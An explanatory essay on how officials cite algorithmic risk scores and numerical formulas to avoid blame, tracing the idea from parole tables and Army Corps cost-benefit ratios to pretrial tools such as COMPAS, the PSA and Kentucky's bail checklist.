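# Algorithmic outputs as a shield for human decisions, and the effect on oversight

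## What does it mean to use an algorithm's output as a shield?

An algorithmic output works as a shield when a decision-maker follows or cites it expecting less blame for the decision. Courts, welfare agencies, schools and hospitals give their staff software that scores the people they decide about. A judge may see an estimate of a defendant's chance of rearrest, and a child-welfare screener may see one for the risk of maltreatment. The usual argument for such tools is that they make decisions more accurate and save time. They may also protect the official, because a decision that follows a score can be easier to defend than one based on the official's own judgement. Arranging or presenting decisions so as to escape blame if they go wrong is called blame avoidance, and the historian Theodore Porter has described officials relying on numbers for protection long before AI.

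The legal scholar Harry Surden describes how this could work at a bail hearing, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Suppose software gives the defendant a high risk score, the judge releases the defendant anyway, and the defendant then commits a crime. Critics can cite a precise-looking number that the judge disregarded. A judge who follows the score instead "can always point to the numerical risk score" as the justification. Detention can be a mistake too, but a defendant in jail has no chance to prove that they would have kept every court date and harmed nobody. The mistakes that people can see are therefore mostly mistaken releases, so a judge who worries about blame has a reason to detain whether or not the score is right. A low score gives similar cover for release.

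That gives judges an incentive, but only field data can show whether they act on it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite a 2019 count that found over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk assessment tools. They also note that judges must often make pretrial decisions quickly and with limited information about the defendant.

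Surden's example contains most of the parts of any such case. The score is a prediction, an estimate of what will happen, such as a 20% chance of rearrest. A rule that somebody chose turns the prediction into a recommendation, which is a proposed action such as "release". The core of that rule is the threshold, the cut-off at which the recommendation changes. The judge is the reviewer, who sees the output in a single case and may accept it or override it by departing from the recommendation. The critics are outside overseers, meaning courts, legislatures, auditors, journalists and affected people who examine decisions from outside the agency.

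The judge owes them accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can assess it and impose consequences. This definition is close to the one that *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. How much an overseer can find out depends on the decision record and on attribution. The decision record is what the agency stores about the case: the output, who decided, when, and why. Attribution is a statement of which person or system made which part of the decision.

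### Following, citing and choosing

The judge in Surden's example follows the score because doing so is safe. A single case file shows almost no trace of this motive, since a judge who studied the case and agreed with the score would sign the same order. Evidence of it would have to come from many cases together. Reviewers would rarely override the score, and they would do so least often where an override exposes them to the most blame, as when a judge releases someone with a high score.

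An official can also decide on other grounds, or with little thought, and then cite the output as the reason. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham adapt the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whom the commercial risk tool COMPAS rated as high risk. They imagine a trial court that weighed the case properly but wrote only that it agreed with the COMPAS report. The decision might be a good one, but Loomis would not be told why the court reached it. In practice, the record of such a decision gives the score in place of reasons.

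Rubel and colleagues do not think that the real court did this. The judge also cited Loomis's conduct and history, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that independent factors must support the scores. But Rubel and colleagues concede that COMPAS may have suggested the result and the judge may have added those reasons afterward. The written reasons would then hide the score's influence, which is the opposite of using the score as a shield. A rule about what judges must write therefore cannot establish what influenced their decisions.

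The remaining form of the shield begins before the output, when someone chooses the tool, threshold or prompt to get the answer they want. Rubel and colleagues explain it with a non-computer example. A department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing, and when complaints come, replies that the committee decided. An agency could similarly set an eligibility threshold to fit its budget, then tell applicants that the system had found them ineligible. An official using a chatbot could reword the prompt until they got the answer they wanted. The discarded thresholds and prompts would be the evidence, if anyone kept them.

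Rubel and colleagues use the chair's case to define agency laundering. Someone who is morally responsible for a matter brings in another person, process or machine that helps cause the result. The responsible person ascribes qualities such as neutrality or reliability to this helper, which obscures the person's own part, and so fails to give an adequate account of what happened. This last failure matters most. A chair who appoints the same committee out of a real commitment to shared government, foreseeing the same result, is not laundering agency, because the chair then has to explain only the decision to delegate. Likewise, delegating a decision to software does not in itself make the software a shield.

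Their public-sector example is harder to classify. The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary formula based on students' test results, and in the formula's first three years of use the district pushed out between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district defended the formula as a reliable measure of student progress, which is not the same as a teacher's contribution to that progress. It also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because any correction meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering, but nothing in their account suggests that the district knew in advance which teachers would score badly, so Houston resembles citing more than the chair's hand-picked committee.

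### Why "the algorithm said so" sounds neutral

Unlike a human decision-maker, software cannot have a personal stake in the case, such as a tie to the defendant or an upcoming re-election, and a fixed formula gives the same output for the same inputs. These differences make the phrase plausible, but it leaves out what people decided before the software produced the number.

Developers decide what an algorithm predicts, and because agencies rarely hold data on the thing they care about, developers choose something recorded to stand in for it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists such substitutions in widely used tools. The child-welfare tool of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to assess maltreatment, but it predicts placement into foster care or multiple referrals within two years. A health-risk tool from the company Optum predicts the cost of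 care to estimate medical need, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and still have low costs. For pretrial risk, COMPAS uses rearrest within two years or failure to appear in court, and rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant does.

People also choose which data a tool learns from. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool used in many American jurisdictions, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues point out that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the thresholds for detention are badly off and courts detain too many people. Another, subtler problem is that past data show only what happened under the decisions officials made. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) applies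 this point to child welfare. If an investigation led to services that helped a family, the records show a good outcome. A model trained on those records without accounting for the investigation will rate similar families as low risk, and the agency will screen out the families most likely to benefit.

Somebody then decided where to set the cutoffs, a step that is unusually well documented for the PSA. The tool gives a defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity. *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from APPR, the initiative that helps courts use the tool, states explicitly that the PSA on its own does not direct a judge to release or detain anyone, or recommend conditions. A local policy team draws up a grid and decides which level of release goes in each box. According to APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, the earliest sites used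 a locally adapted grid that also matched scores and charges to a recommended pretrial decision. The current guide leaves detention out of the grid.

Two of these grids show how much the local choice matters. For a defendant who scores 5 on both scales, the Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California, gives a 55% likelihood of staying free of arrest and a 69% likelihood of appearing in court, and assigns release level 2 out of 3. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair of scores in risk level 5, its highest. The grids differ in how many levels they have and what each level entails, so the comparison does not measure how much harsher one place is, but it shows that the same prediction gets a middle level in one place and the top level in another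 because two groups of people filled in their grids differently. The Arizona Courts apply a rule before using the grid. For certain listed charges, the recommendation is maximum conditions if the judge releases the defendant, whatever the two scores are.

A judge who says that the PSA called for strict conditions is therefore citing a local policy. APPR advises that judges sit on the team that writes it, along with prosecutors, defence attorneys and jail staff, so a judge may be sheltering behind a rule they helped to draft. The guide also tells teams to fit the conditions to their monitoring resources, so money can influence the policy too. Liu and colleagues write more generally that automated systems may lend legitimacy to cost-cutting measures that keep resources scarce.

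### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

A reviewer may also follow a bad recommendation because they sincerely trust it. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes an example from 1988. The American cruiser Vincennes, equipped with the Aegis system for tracking aircraft, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed Aegis gave the cruiser's crew information they lacked.

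Unlike those captains, who believed the machine, an official who wants a shield may privately think the score worthless. Writers often conflate believing an output with using it as a shield. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a study for the Council of Europe, mentions that people may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility, and in the next sentence defines "automation bias" as the tendency to believe computers or to follow their advice. It also offers the explanation that reviewers "rubber stamp" outputs because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else.

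The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Evidence that a tool is inaccurate should weaken automation bias, but it will not sway a reviewer who wants protection from blame, so long as outside overseers still respect the score. Removing the threat of blame should sway that reviewer but leave automation bias in place. Neither change gives an overworked reviewer more time.

Institutions can also shift blame onto the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) coined the title phrase for people who are blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technical system. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators did make serious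 mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a crucial tank, and managers had left a recurring fault with clogged filters unrepaired. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking had been switched off.

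Elish's evidence is press coverage and accident reports about people who operate machines, so applying the idea to judges and caseworkers goes beyond that evidence, though it is a natural extension. When a decision goes wrong, a caseworker can use the tool as a shield by saying that the tool recommended it. The agency can make the caseworker a crumple zone for the same decision by saying that the tool only advises and a human being always decides. Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but by the time the press reported it, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

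### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four features of computing that hinder accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restated them for machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data.

The barrier of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody is clearly to blame for what it does. The Therac-25 is the standard example here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the manufacturer was at fault, but that investigators found it hard to blame any one person because software errors, poor testing and a weak response to accident reports had all played a part. Machine learning involves even more people. One group frames the problem and collects data, another trains and compares models, and a third monitors the chosen model in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose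 model that another company trained without this use in mind. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the harm as a technical problem that people can solve.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the "bug". If everyone accepts that software always contains errors, each error seems to be nobody's fault. In 1996 this excuse could be easy to see through, but machine learning has made it more plausible, because a statistical model is bound to get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. If accuracy then drops in use, they can call the drop a bug without asking whether they tested the system carelessly.

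Blaming the computer is the barrier most similar to using an output as a shield. Nissenbaum argued that once people have found one explanation for a harm, they tend to underestimate the human part in it. A computer can cause harm, as a bullet can, but neither has intentions. Cooper and colleagues add that people can now blame mathematics instead of the computer. When journalists reported racial bias in COMPAS, its developer, Northpointe, answered that different statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which the tool showed no bias. The definitions are indeed incompatible, but somebody still had to choose which one the tool would satisfy. The shield differs from this barrier because it can work even if nobody blames the computer, as long as people accept that a reasonable official would have followed its output.

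The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. In machine learning, Cooper and colleagues point to vendors that refuse independent audits by claiming trade secrecy. The same secrecy kept the Houston teachers from checking how the proprietary formula had produced their scores. Cooper and colleagues also describe vendors that blame the human user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A vendor may therefore blame a reviewer who relied on its tool for cover, saying the fault lay in how the reviewer used it.

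## How did officials use numbers and formulas to avoid blame before AI?

Officials used calculation to protect themselves from blame long before computers. The historian Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that distrust of officials explains more of the spread of numbers in government than a common explanation, that administrators copied the natural sciences because numbers had worked so well there. Officials whom superiors and the public trust can say that a decision was a matter of judgement, but distrusted officials need a rule that appears to leave them nothing to decide, because it makes them harder to accuse of favouritism.

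Porter draws some of his evidence from the order in which fields adopted statistical tests. A significance test calculates how easily chance alone could have produced a result, and the researcher counts the result only if it passes a cut-off fixed beforehand. Social and biological researchers adopted these tests before physicists did, which suggests that the tests did not spread from the most advanced sciences. In psychology, the early users worked in educational testing and in parapsychology, where claims seemed so doubtful that researchers needed any sign of objectivity they could find. American drug regulators wanted objective tools because outsiders could hardly tell expert judgement from arbitrariness. Porter accepts that researchers also had good scientific reasons for using statistics, so distrust was one cause among several, and a set of chosen cases cannot show how much it contributed.

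Distrust can force a profession to rely less on its own judgement, as it did with American accountants. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that a company's figures often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. Government regulators wanted standard categories instead, and the accountants largely lost. They had to set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. In return, they got some protection. An accountant who vouches for a company that then fails may face lawsuits from investors, while one who reports only the standard figures has given no opinion that could prove wrong. Porter thinks distrust explains why accountants may offer so little besides numbers, though they would need numbers anyway to count money.

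*Trust in Numbers* (Porter, 2020; first published in 1995) contrasts accountants with nineteenth-century British actuaries, who used more advanced mathematics. In 1853, a parliamentary committee looked for fixed rules to tell sound life-insurance companies from unsound ones. Leading actuaries answered that no formula could replace the judgement of an experienced professional. They had the social standing to be believed, and they largely kept their discretion. Their resistance suggests that strict rules do not come from mature mathematics.

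### The Army Corps of Engineers

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for navigation and flood control on American rivers. Cost-benefit analysis compares a project's expected benefits, in money, with its cost. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, points out that it took its modern form in agencies like the Corps, and that engineers practised it before economists joined in. The idea that a public project should be worth its cost was already centuries old. The Corps could apply that principle loosely because the members of Congress who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and seldom examined the figures closely.

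The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to find a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one before Congress could authorise a flood-control project, and within a few years similar laws covered navigation and irrigation. The ratio depends on assumptions, even though it sounds definite. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and prevents $500,000 of flood damage a year for 50 years. Benefits that arrive later are worth less today, so the engineer must choose an interest rate at which to discount them. At 3%, the benefits are worth about $12.9 million and the ratio is 1.29. At 5%, they are worth about $9.1 million and the ratio is 0.91, so the dam fails the test.

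The new laws also brought far more money into dams and waterways, which drew stronger opponents. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as government interference in their business. They argued that the Corps exaggerated the value of this power by ignoring how demand changes over the day. Railroads, which stood to lose freight to canals and rivers, made similar complaints about the Corps's estimates of what shippers would save. Both industries sent representatives to congressional hearings, which had until then been friendly, and made the Corps explain how it sampled its data and forecast traffic, and which interest rates it assumed. They stopped few projects, but the Corps could no longer defend its figures by saying that its engineers knew best, and it had to write its methods down.

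The Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency that built irrigation dams in the western states, caused the Corps more trouble than the companies did. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them was to depend on whether the dam would bring more benefits for flood control or for irrigation. Each agency measured those benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. Congress supported the Corps, President Roosevelt supported the Bureau, and local interests joined the open dispute, which lasted more than a decade. Because the figures depended on which agency calculated them, they could not protect either one. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, pressed for uniform methods, and academic economists increasingly came in to apply them.

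The ratio only partly shielded the Corps. It let the agency answer a charge of favouritism with a calculation, and most of the contested projects went ahead. But Congress had made the calculation compulsory and opponents had forced the Corps to explain it, so the agency lost some of its freedom. Porter also writes more about general distrust than about blame for a particular failure, such as a dam that proves useless. He describes the power of economists who use cost-benefit analysis as "grounded in a presumption of impotence". Others let them take part in important decisions because they seem to add nothing of their own, so being caught exercising choice damages them.

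### Rules that decide in advance

Political scientists who study blame avoidance usually assume a more calculating official. In the 1980s Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. One of Weaver's examples is indexing. A legislature can vote periodically on how much to raise pensions, or it can pass a formula that raises them automatically with prices. Voting for an increase earns politicians gratitude, but it also exposes them to blame, since some people will find any figure too low and others too expensive. Under the formula, pensions go up without any politician having decided the amount that year.

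Politicians give up most of their say when they pass an indexing formula, which then takes effect unless they act to stop it. A judge or parole board that receives a risk score, by contrast, still has to decide each case and can therefore still be asked why.

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) applies similar reasoning to organisations. One strategy he describes is "protocolization", or replacing discretion with set procedures. If a decision turns out badly, the official can say that they followed the procedure. Another is to hand over part of the decision, as when officials ruling on early release for dangerous offenders get an expert commission to support them. A scoring tool can serve both purposes, since it gives the official a procedure to follow and outside experts to refer to.

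Procedures often have simpler explanations than blame avoidance. A welfare office may write one so that new staff treat similar claims alike, and a hospital may write one because patients kept getting the wrong drug. Indexing protects pensioners from inflation whether or not it also spares politicians an argument. Since a rule can serve a practical purpose and also shield officials, its existence does not show why they adopted it. Blame avoidance would be a more likely motive if officials dropped a procedure once nobody could blame them, or if procedures spread fastest in the offices most exposed to criticism even though errors were no more common there.

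### Parole tables in Illinois

Parole boards are a likely place to find officials using numbers to avoid blame, because newspapers report their mistakes. A board decides whether to release a prisoner under supervision before the sentence ends. In a study published in 1928, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Schuessler (1955) explains the method in *Parole Prediction*. Burgess sorted the men on 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man received one point for every item on which he belonged to a group that broke parole less often than average. Parole was broken by 1.5% of the men with 16 points or more and 76% of those with two to four.

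The gap between these groups is large, but few men were in them. The table that Schuessler reprints covers 1,000 men, about 285 of whom broke parole. Predicting success for every man would have been wrong about 285 times. Predicting failure instead for the two lowest groups, in which most men did fail, would have cut the errors to about 243, a 15% reduction. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Duncan used this kind of comparison to assess 22 published tables, and Schuessler reports that the average reduction was 16%.

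Illinois began to use the tables in 1933. Gault (1933) announced in *Underpinning Parole in Illinois* that the board would base its action on them "after the manner of life-insurance companies". The actual practice was looser. A sociologist gave the board a report on each applicant, with the percentage of similar men who could be expected to break parole, but the board also received a psychiatrist's report and information about the man's criminal history, job and home, and heard him in person. Burgess (1936) warned prison officials in a speech, *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, that the percentage would not serve its purpose if boards used it too mechanically. A man in a group with a 30% violation rate might belong to the 30% or to the other 70%, and the board had to judge which.

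The parole system Burgess spoke for was under attack. Chicago newspapers had published editorials with titles such as "Sloppy Parole" and "Abolish the Parole Board?". They mentioned parole whenever the police arrested a paroled man but never reported on parolees who obeyed the law. Board members were sensitive to this coverage, and public feeling limited whom they felt free to release. A single serious crime by a parolee could bring attacks on the whole system and make employers unwilling to take other parolees. Some prisoners blamed the newspapers when the board turned them down, saying that another man's crime had spoiled their chances.

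The only answer Burgess knew to the public's reaction to dramatic parole failures was to appeal to statistics. Seven years earlier, a committee that included him had recommended that the board publish annual, expert-audited figures on how parole was working. These figures would have defended parole as a whole, and outsiders could have checked them. Burgess did not propose citing one man's score to defend that man's release.

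Burgess's 1936 figures also show how easily such a defence can go wrong. At one prison, 40% fewer parolees had failed than the table predicted. The board had chosen many low-risk men, but even after Burgess allowed for this, failures were 18.8% below the prediction. Burgess partly credited better selection and supervision, but later checks suggest that the table also overestimated the risk. Schuessler describes a study of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, whose violation rates were consistently lower than an updated Illinois table had predicted. A study of 8,013 parolees from 1936 to 1944 found the same. Violations had fallen in every score group since the years the table was based on, which Schuessler attributes to conditions in society at large. A board member who used the old percentages to refuse parole would have judged the risk too high. Ohlin's remedy was to adjust the table every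 year, based on how recent parolees had behaved in their first year outside.

None of this shows that board members used the tables as cover. Neither Burgess nor Schuessler describes one who answered a critic by pointing to a score, and there is better evidence that most officials did not want the tables. Glaser (1983) reports in *Towards More Rational Decisions on Criminals* that judges and parole boards opposed them from the 1920s into the 1960s, saying that they already considered the same facts and that every case was unique. They especially disliked the idea that a clerk with a table could decide a prisoner's fate in place of a highly educated judge or board member. In the mid-1950s, Schuessler knew of only one state, Illinois, that regularly compiled such tables and used them to select people for parole.

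Parole boards that feared blame may have turned down the tables, which might have protected them, partly because refusing parole was already safe. As at bail hearings, people notice mistaken releases but not needless detention, a point that Glaser, a criminologist, makes about both judges and parole boards. A good score would mainly have helped a member who wanted to release someone, and a bad one would have left a warning in the file. But boards could not refuse everyone, because prisons fill up, so a way of picking the safest prisoners had some value to them. Glaser does not test whether this reasoning influenced the boards. The objection about clerks suggests a simpler motive, that board members valued their discretion and the standing that came with it.

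Glaser illustrates the pull toward caution with a 1930s study of 1,000 New York schoolchildren. Doctors recommended removing the tonsils of 45% of the children who still had them. A second set of doctors, who did not know this, examined the children the first had passed as healthy and recommended the operation for 46% of them. A third set recommended it for 44% of the rest. A doctor who did not operate could expect complaints if an infection followed, whereas an infection after an operation only showed that the operation had not been enough. However, the study did not measure fear of complaints, and Glaser himself suggests that the steady percentages could also come from an unconscious quota.

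### What scores did to parole decisions

In the early 1970s the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organisation, tested whether a score changes what parole board members do. It used real decisions of the US Board of Parole, which decided on the release of federal prisoners. The researchers first needed a scoring table that the board would accept. Members had little confidence in one from California, because it used only seven facts and ignored how a prisoner had behaved in prison and what he planned to do after release. At a workshop in June 1971, parole board members had argued that a table would win more support if it considered a prisoner's progress in prison. The researchers then built a 20-item table on Burgess's model, using the records of just 315 former prisoners, and the board reacted favourably.

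Between November 1971 and June 1972, the researchers sorted cases by a digit of the prisoner's identification number, which came close to random assignment. In some cases members saw the score, in others they had to write down their own estimate of the prisoner's chances, and in the rest they did both or neither. The table below gives the average number of months members postponed a case, counting immediate parole as zero.

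| What members had | Decisions | All cases | Lowest scores (1–7) | Highest scores (17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and own estimate | 575 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| Own estimate only | 477 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Score only | 173 | 8.5 | 12.9 | 4.0 |
| Neither | 956 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 4.6 |

Members were more pessimistic than the records justified. They estimated the average chance of success at about 61%, while the table put it at about 70%. Seeing the table's figure did not change their average estimate, though it should have raised it. Members moved toward the table's figure mostly when it was lower than they had expected. Prisoners with low scores waited about three months longer when members had a score or had to make an estimate, while those with the best scores waited only about half a month less when the file included a score.

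Members who saw no score, and only had to estimate the risk themselves, also postponed cases for longer. Officials who feared blame for releases might well behave like this, but protection from a score cannot explain a change in cases that had none. Thinking about risk seems to have been enough to make members more cautious. The experiment did not examine blame, and it found no significant effect on whether members granted parole at the hearing, only on how long they postponed the case. It also shows why studies that compare officials before and after a tool arrives, including studies of today's bail tools, can be hard to interpret. The tool gives officials a number but also makes them think about risk, and the effect of thinking about risk is easy to mistake for deference to the number.

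### Guidelines and the cost of a fixed rule

Boards became more willing to use formulas in the 1970s, after Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins, who directed the federal project, found a form that suited them. Their guideline was a grid, with the seriousness of the offence along one side and the risk of reoffending along the other. Each box contained a recommended range of punishment. In Glaser's example, a murderer with no earlier offences might get a range of 8 to 10 years, while one with three previous convictions and a history of drug addiction might get 20 years to life. Members could go outside the range but were asked to record why. Every six months the federal board reviewed these reasons and could change the grid. Glaser reports that most American parole boards used such guidelines by 1983.

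The first federal ranges were the punishments the board had given to most similar prisoners in earlier years. A member who said the guideline required ten years was therefore citing the board's own past practice, much as a judge who cites the PSA today is citing a local policy. This probably made the grid easier to accept than a table from outside the board. It also meant that any unfairness in the board's past decisions could continue under the name of a guideline, at least until the board revised it.

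*Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* describes the guidelines as a response to critics who called parole decisions arbitrary, inconsistent and inaccurate. That account fits Porter's argument, but distrust of parole boards was not new. Chicago newspapers had attacked their board in the 1930s, and most states still did without tables. One difference is that the newspapers thought boards released too many criminals, a complaint that a uniform rule addresses only if it is also strict. A uniform rule does address the later critics' charge that similar prisoners were treated differently because different people heard their cases.

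A rule can only give officials this protection if they usually follow it, which limits their own discretion, so some formulas also made officials easier to hold to account. Before the guidelines, a board member could refuse parole on a general impression. Under them, a prisoner could argue that the board had put the offence in the wrong row, or ask why it had gone above the range. Similarly, once the law required the benefits of the Corps's projects to exceed their costs, railroads and electricity companies no longer had to argue about whether the government should build dams at all. They could challenge the estimate of freight or the interest rate in the Corps's own terms.

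People also look for ways around rules. Porter's example is income tax, where accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write more rules to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in the new rules. An agency can also work around its own formula. The Corps could not ignore the ratio, but the interest rate in the earlier example would have been enough to justify a doubtful dam.

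Much of this carries over to AI. Officials whom the public distrusts still have reason to prefer a decision that looks impersonal. People also still make the important choices before the calculation starts, such as setting a threshold, much as the Corps chose an interest rate. The history of the tables does not show whether a formula decides better than an official.

The biggest change is in how easily an opponent can check the calculation. Anyone who had a prisoner's file and Burgess's list could add up the points, and the Corps had to explain its assumptions in public hearings. The Houston teachers could not check their EVAAS scores because the formula was proprietary. An official who cites a secret formula gets the authority of a number without having to defend the method, something the Corps never managed for long. Challenging even an open method takes time and money. The Corps faced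 large companies that could pay experts to study a single project for months. A defendant at a bail hearing or a family applying for benefits has far less of both, so a weak score may go unchallenged.

A chatbot's answer is even less like the older formulas. The ratio and the parole table protected officials because they seemed to give everybody the same result, and the Kings River dispute showed how quickly officials lose that protection when the results seem to differ. A chatbot's answer can change when the official rewords the question, so it does not bind the official as a published table would, although it may look just as impersonal to the person affected by the decision.

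## Do officials follow recommendations because it protects them?

Some officials probably follow recommendations because it protects them, but the evidence that recommendations change decisions is better than the evidence about why. In 2011 Kentucky began recommending release without payment for most defendants, and its judges then demanded money from fewer of them, even though the method of predicting risk had not changed. Judges who wanted protection from blame would behave this way, but so would judges who disliked having to give reasons or who thought they should do what the legislature asked.

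### How a recommendation could change a decision without informing it

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models a judge who worries only about reputation. The judge either sets money bail, which a defendant must post to leave jail, or releases the defendant without payment, which Albright calls lenient bail.

If the judge sets money bail, the defendant may be unable to pay and stay in jail. Nobody can check whether that detention was necessary, so the model gives it some cost to the judge. If the defendant pays, leaves and commits a crime, the judge loses nothing, because being strict now looks right. Lenient bail carries a different danger. The defendant may commit misconduct, meaning a new offence or a missed court date, and the judge will then appear to have made a mistake. The judge therefore sets money bail when

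Pr(misconduct) × cost of a visible mistake > Pr(detention) × cost of detention.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, and each detention lowers the judge's reputation by 10 units. Setting money bail then loses the judge 5 units on average. If a visible mistake loses the judge 40 units, the judge sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5/40, or 12.5%. Now suppose the legislature recommends lenient bail for these defendants. A judge whose decision goes wrong can say it followed the recommendation, so the mistake loses only 25 units, and the cut-off rises to 5/25, or 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk, who would have faced money bail before, now gets lenient bail, even though nobody has learned anything new about that defendant.

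A recommendation can also make a reviewer more cautious. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a reviewer who suffers an extra loss for any mistake made against the recommendation. Suppose jailing a harmless defendant carries a loss of 1 and releasing one who offends carries a loss of 4. The judge should then release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the tool recommends jail, and a mistaken release against its advice adds a loss of 5, the cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. A judge who puts the risk at 15% after considering the recommendation and listening to the defendant will now choose jail, despite believing release is the better decision.

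In such cases the judge's knowledge of the defendant goes unused. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make decisions worse than if the reviewer had received no recommendation, for instance when departing from it has serious consequences for the reviewer and the algorithm has much less information than the reviewer. They suggest that designers reduce how often the algorithm gives the recommendation that reviewers are afraid to override, and have it return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. They also accept that extra pressure to follow recommendations can help if the reviewer and the designer disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, a legislature that thinks judges jail too many people may want them to follow the recommendations of an algorithm it provides.

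In Albright's model, following a recommendation softens the consequences of a mistake for the judge, while in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, departing from it makes them worse. But needless detention seldom draws criticism, even when the tool recommended release. So if Kentucky's judges were responding to blame, they were responding mainly to the protection the recommendation gave them, and much less to a fear of overriding it.

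### What happened in Kentucky

Kentucky's risk tool was a checklist of twelve questions (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*), and anyone could add up the score by hand. A defendant with a case already pending received 7 points, for example, and one with an earlier misdemeanour conviction received 2. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

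On 8 June 2011 a new law began recommending lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change the checklist. The legislature wanted to reduce the number of people in jail. About 90% of cases scored below its threshold of 14, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a threshold set to match judges' existing practice would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4.

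Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. She left out some minor offences for which the new law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of defendants. If a recommendation only conveys information, it should have had no effect, because judges could already learn the risk level. If it reduces the consequences of a mistake for judges, lenient bail should have become more common, but only for defendants who scored below 14.

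One of Albright's methods, called differences-in-differences, compares the change in the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. Anything that affected all defendants equally, such as a general shift in judges' mood, cancels out. The rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the other group, an increase of about 50% from its earlier level of 31%. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did before the law took effect, but the data cover less than three months of that period.

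The other method compares only defendants near the threshold. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 had a recommendation of lenient bail. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant it just below the threshold than just above it. Part of this gap had other causes. The officer described defendants with 14 points as "high risk", and they were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Albright subtracts the earlier gap from the later one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities, and attributes the remaining 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. This is an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who received lenient bail.

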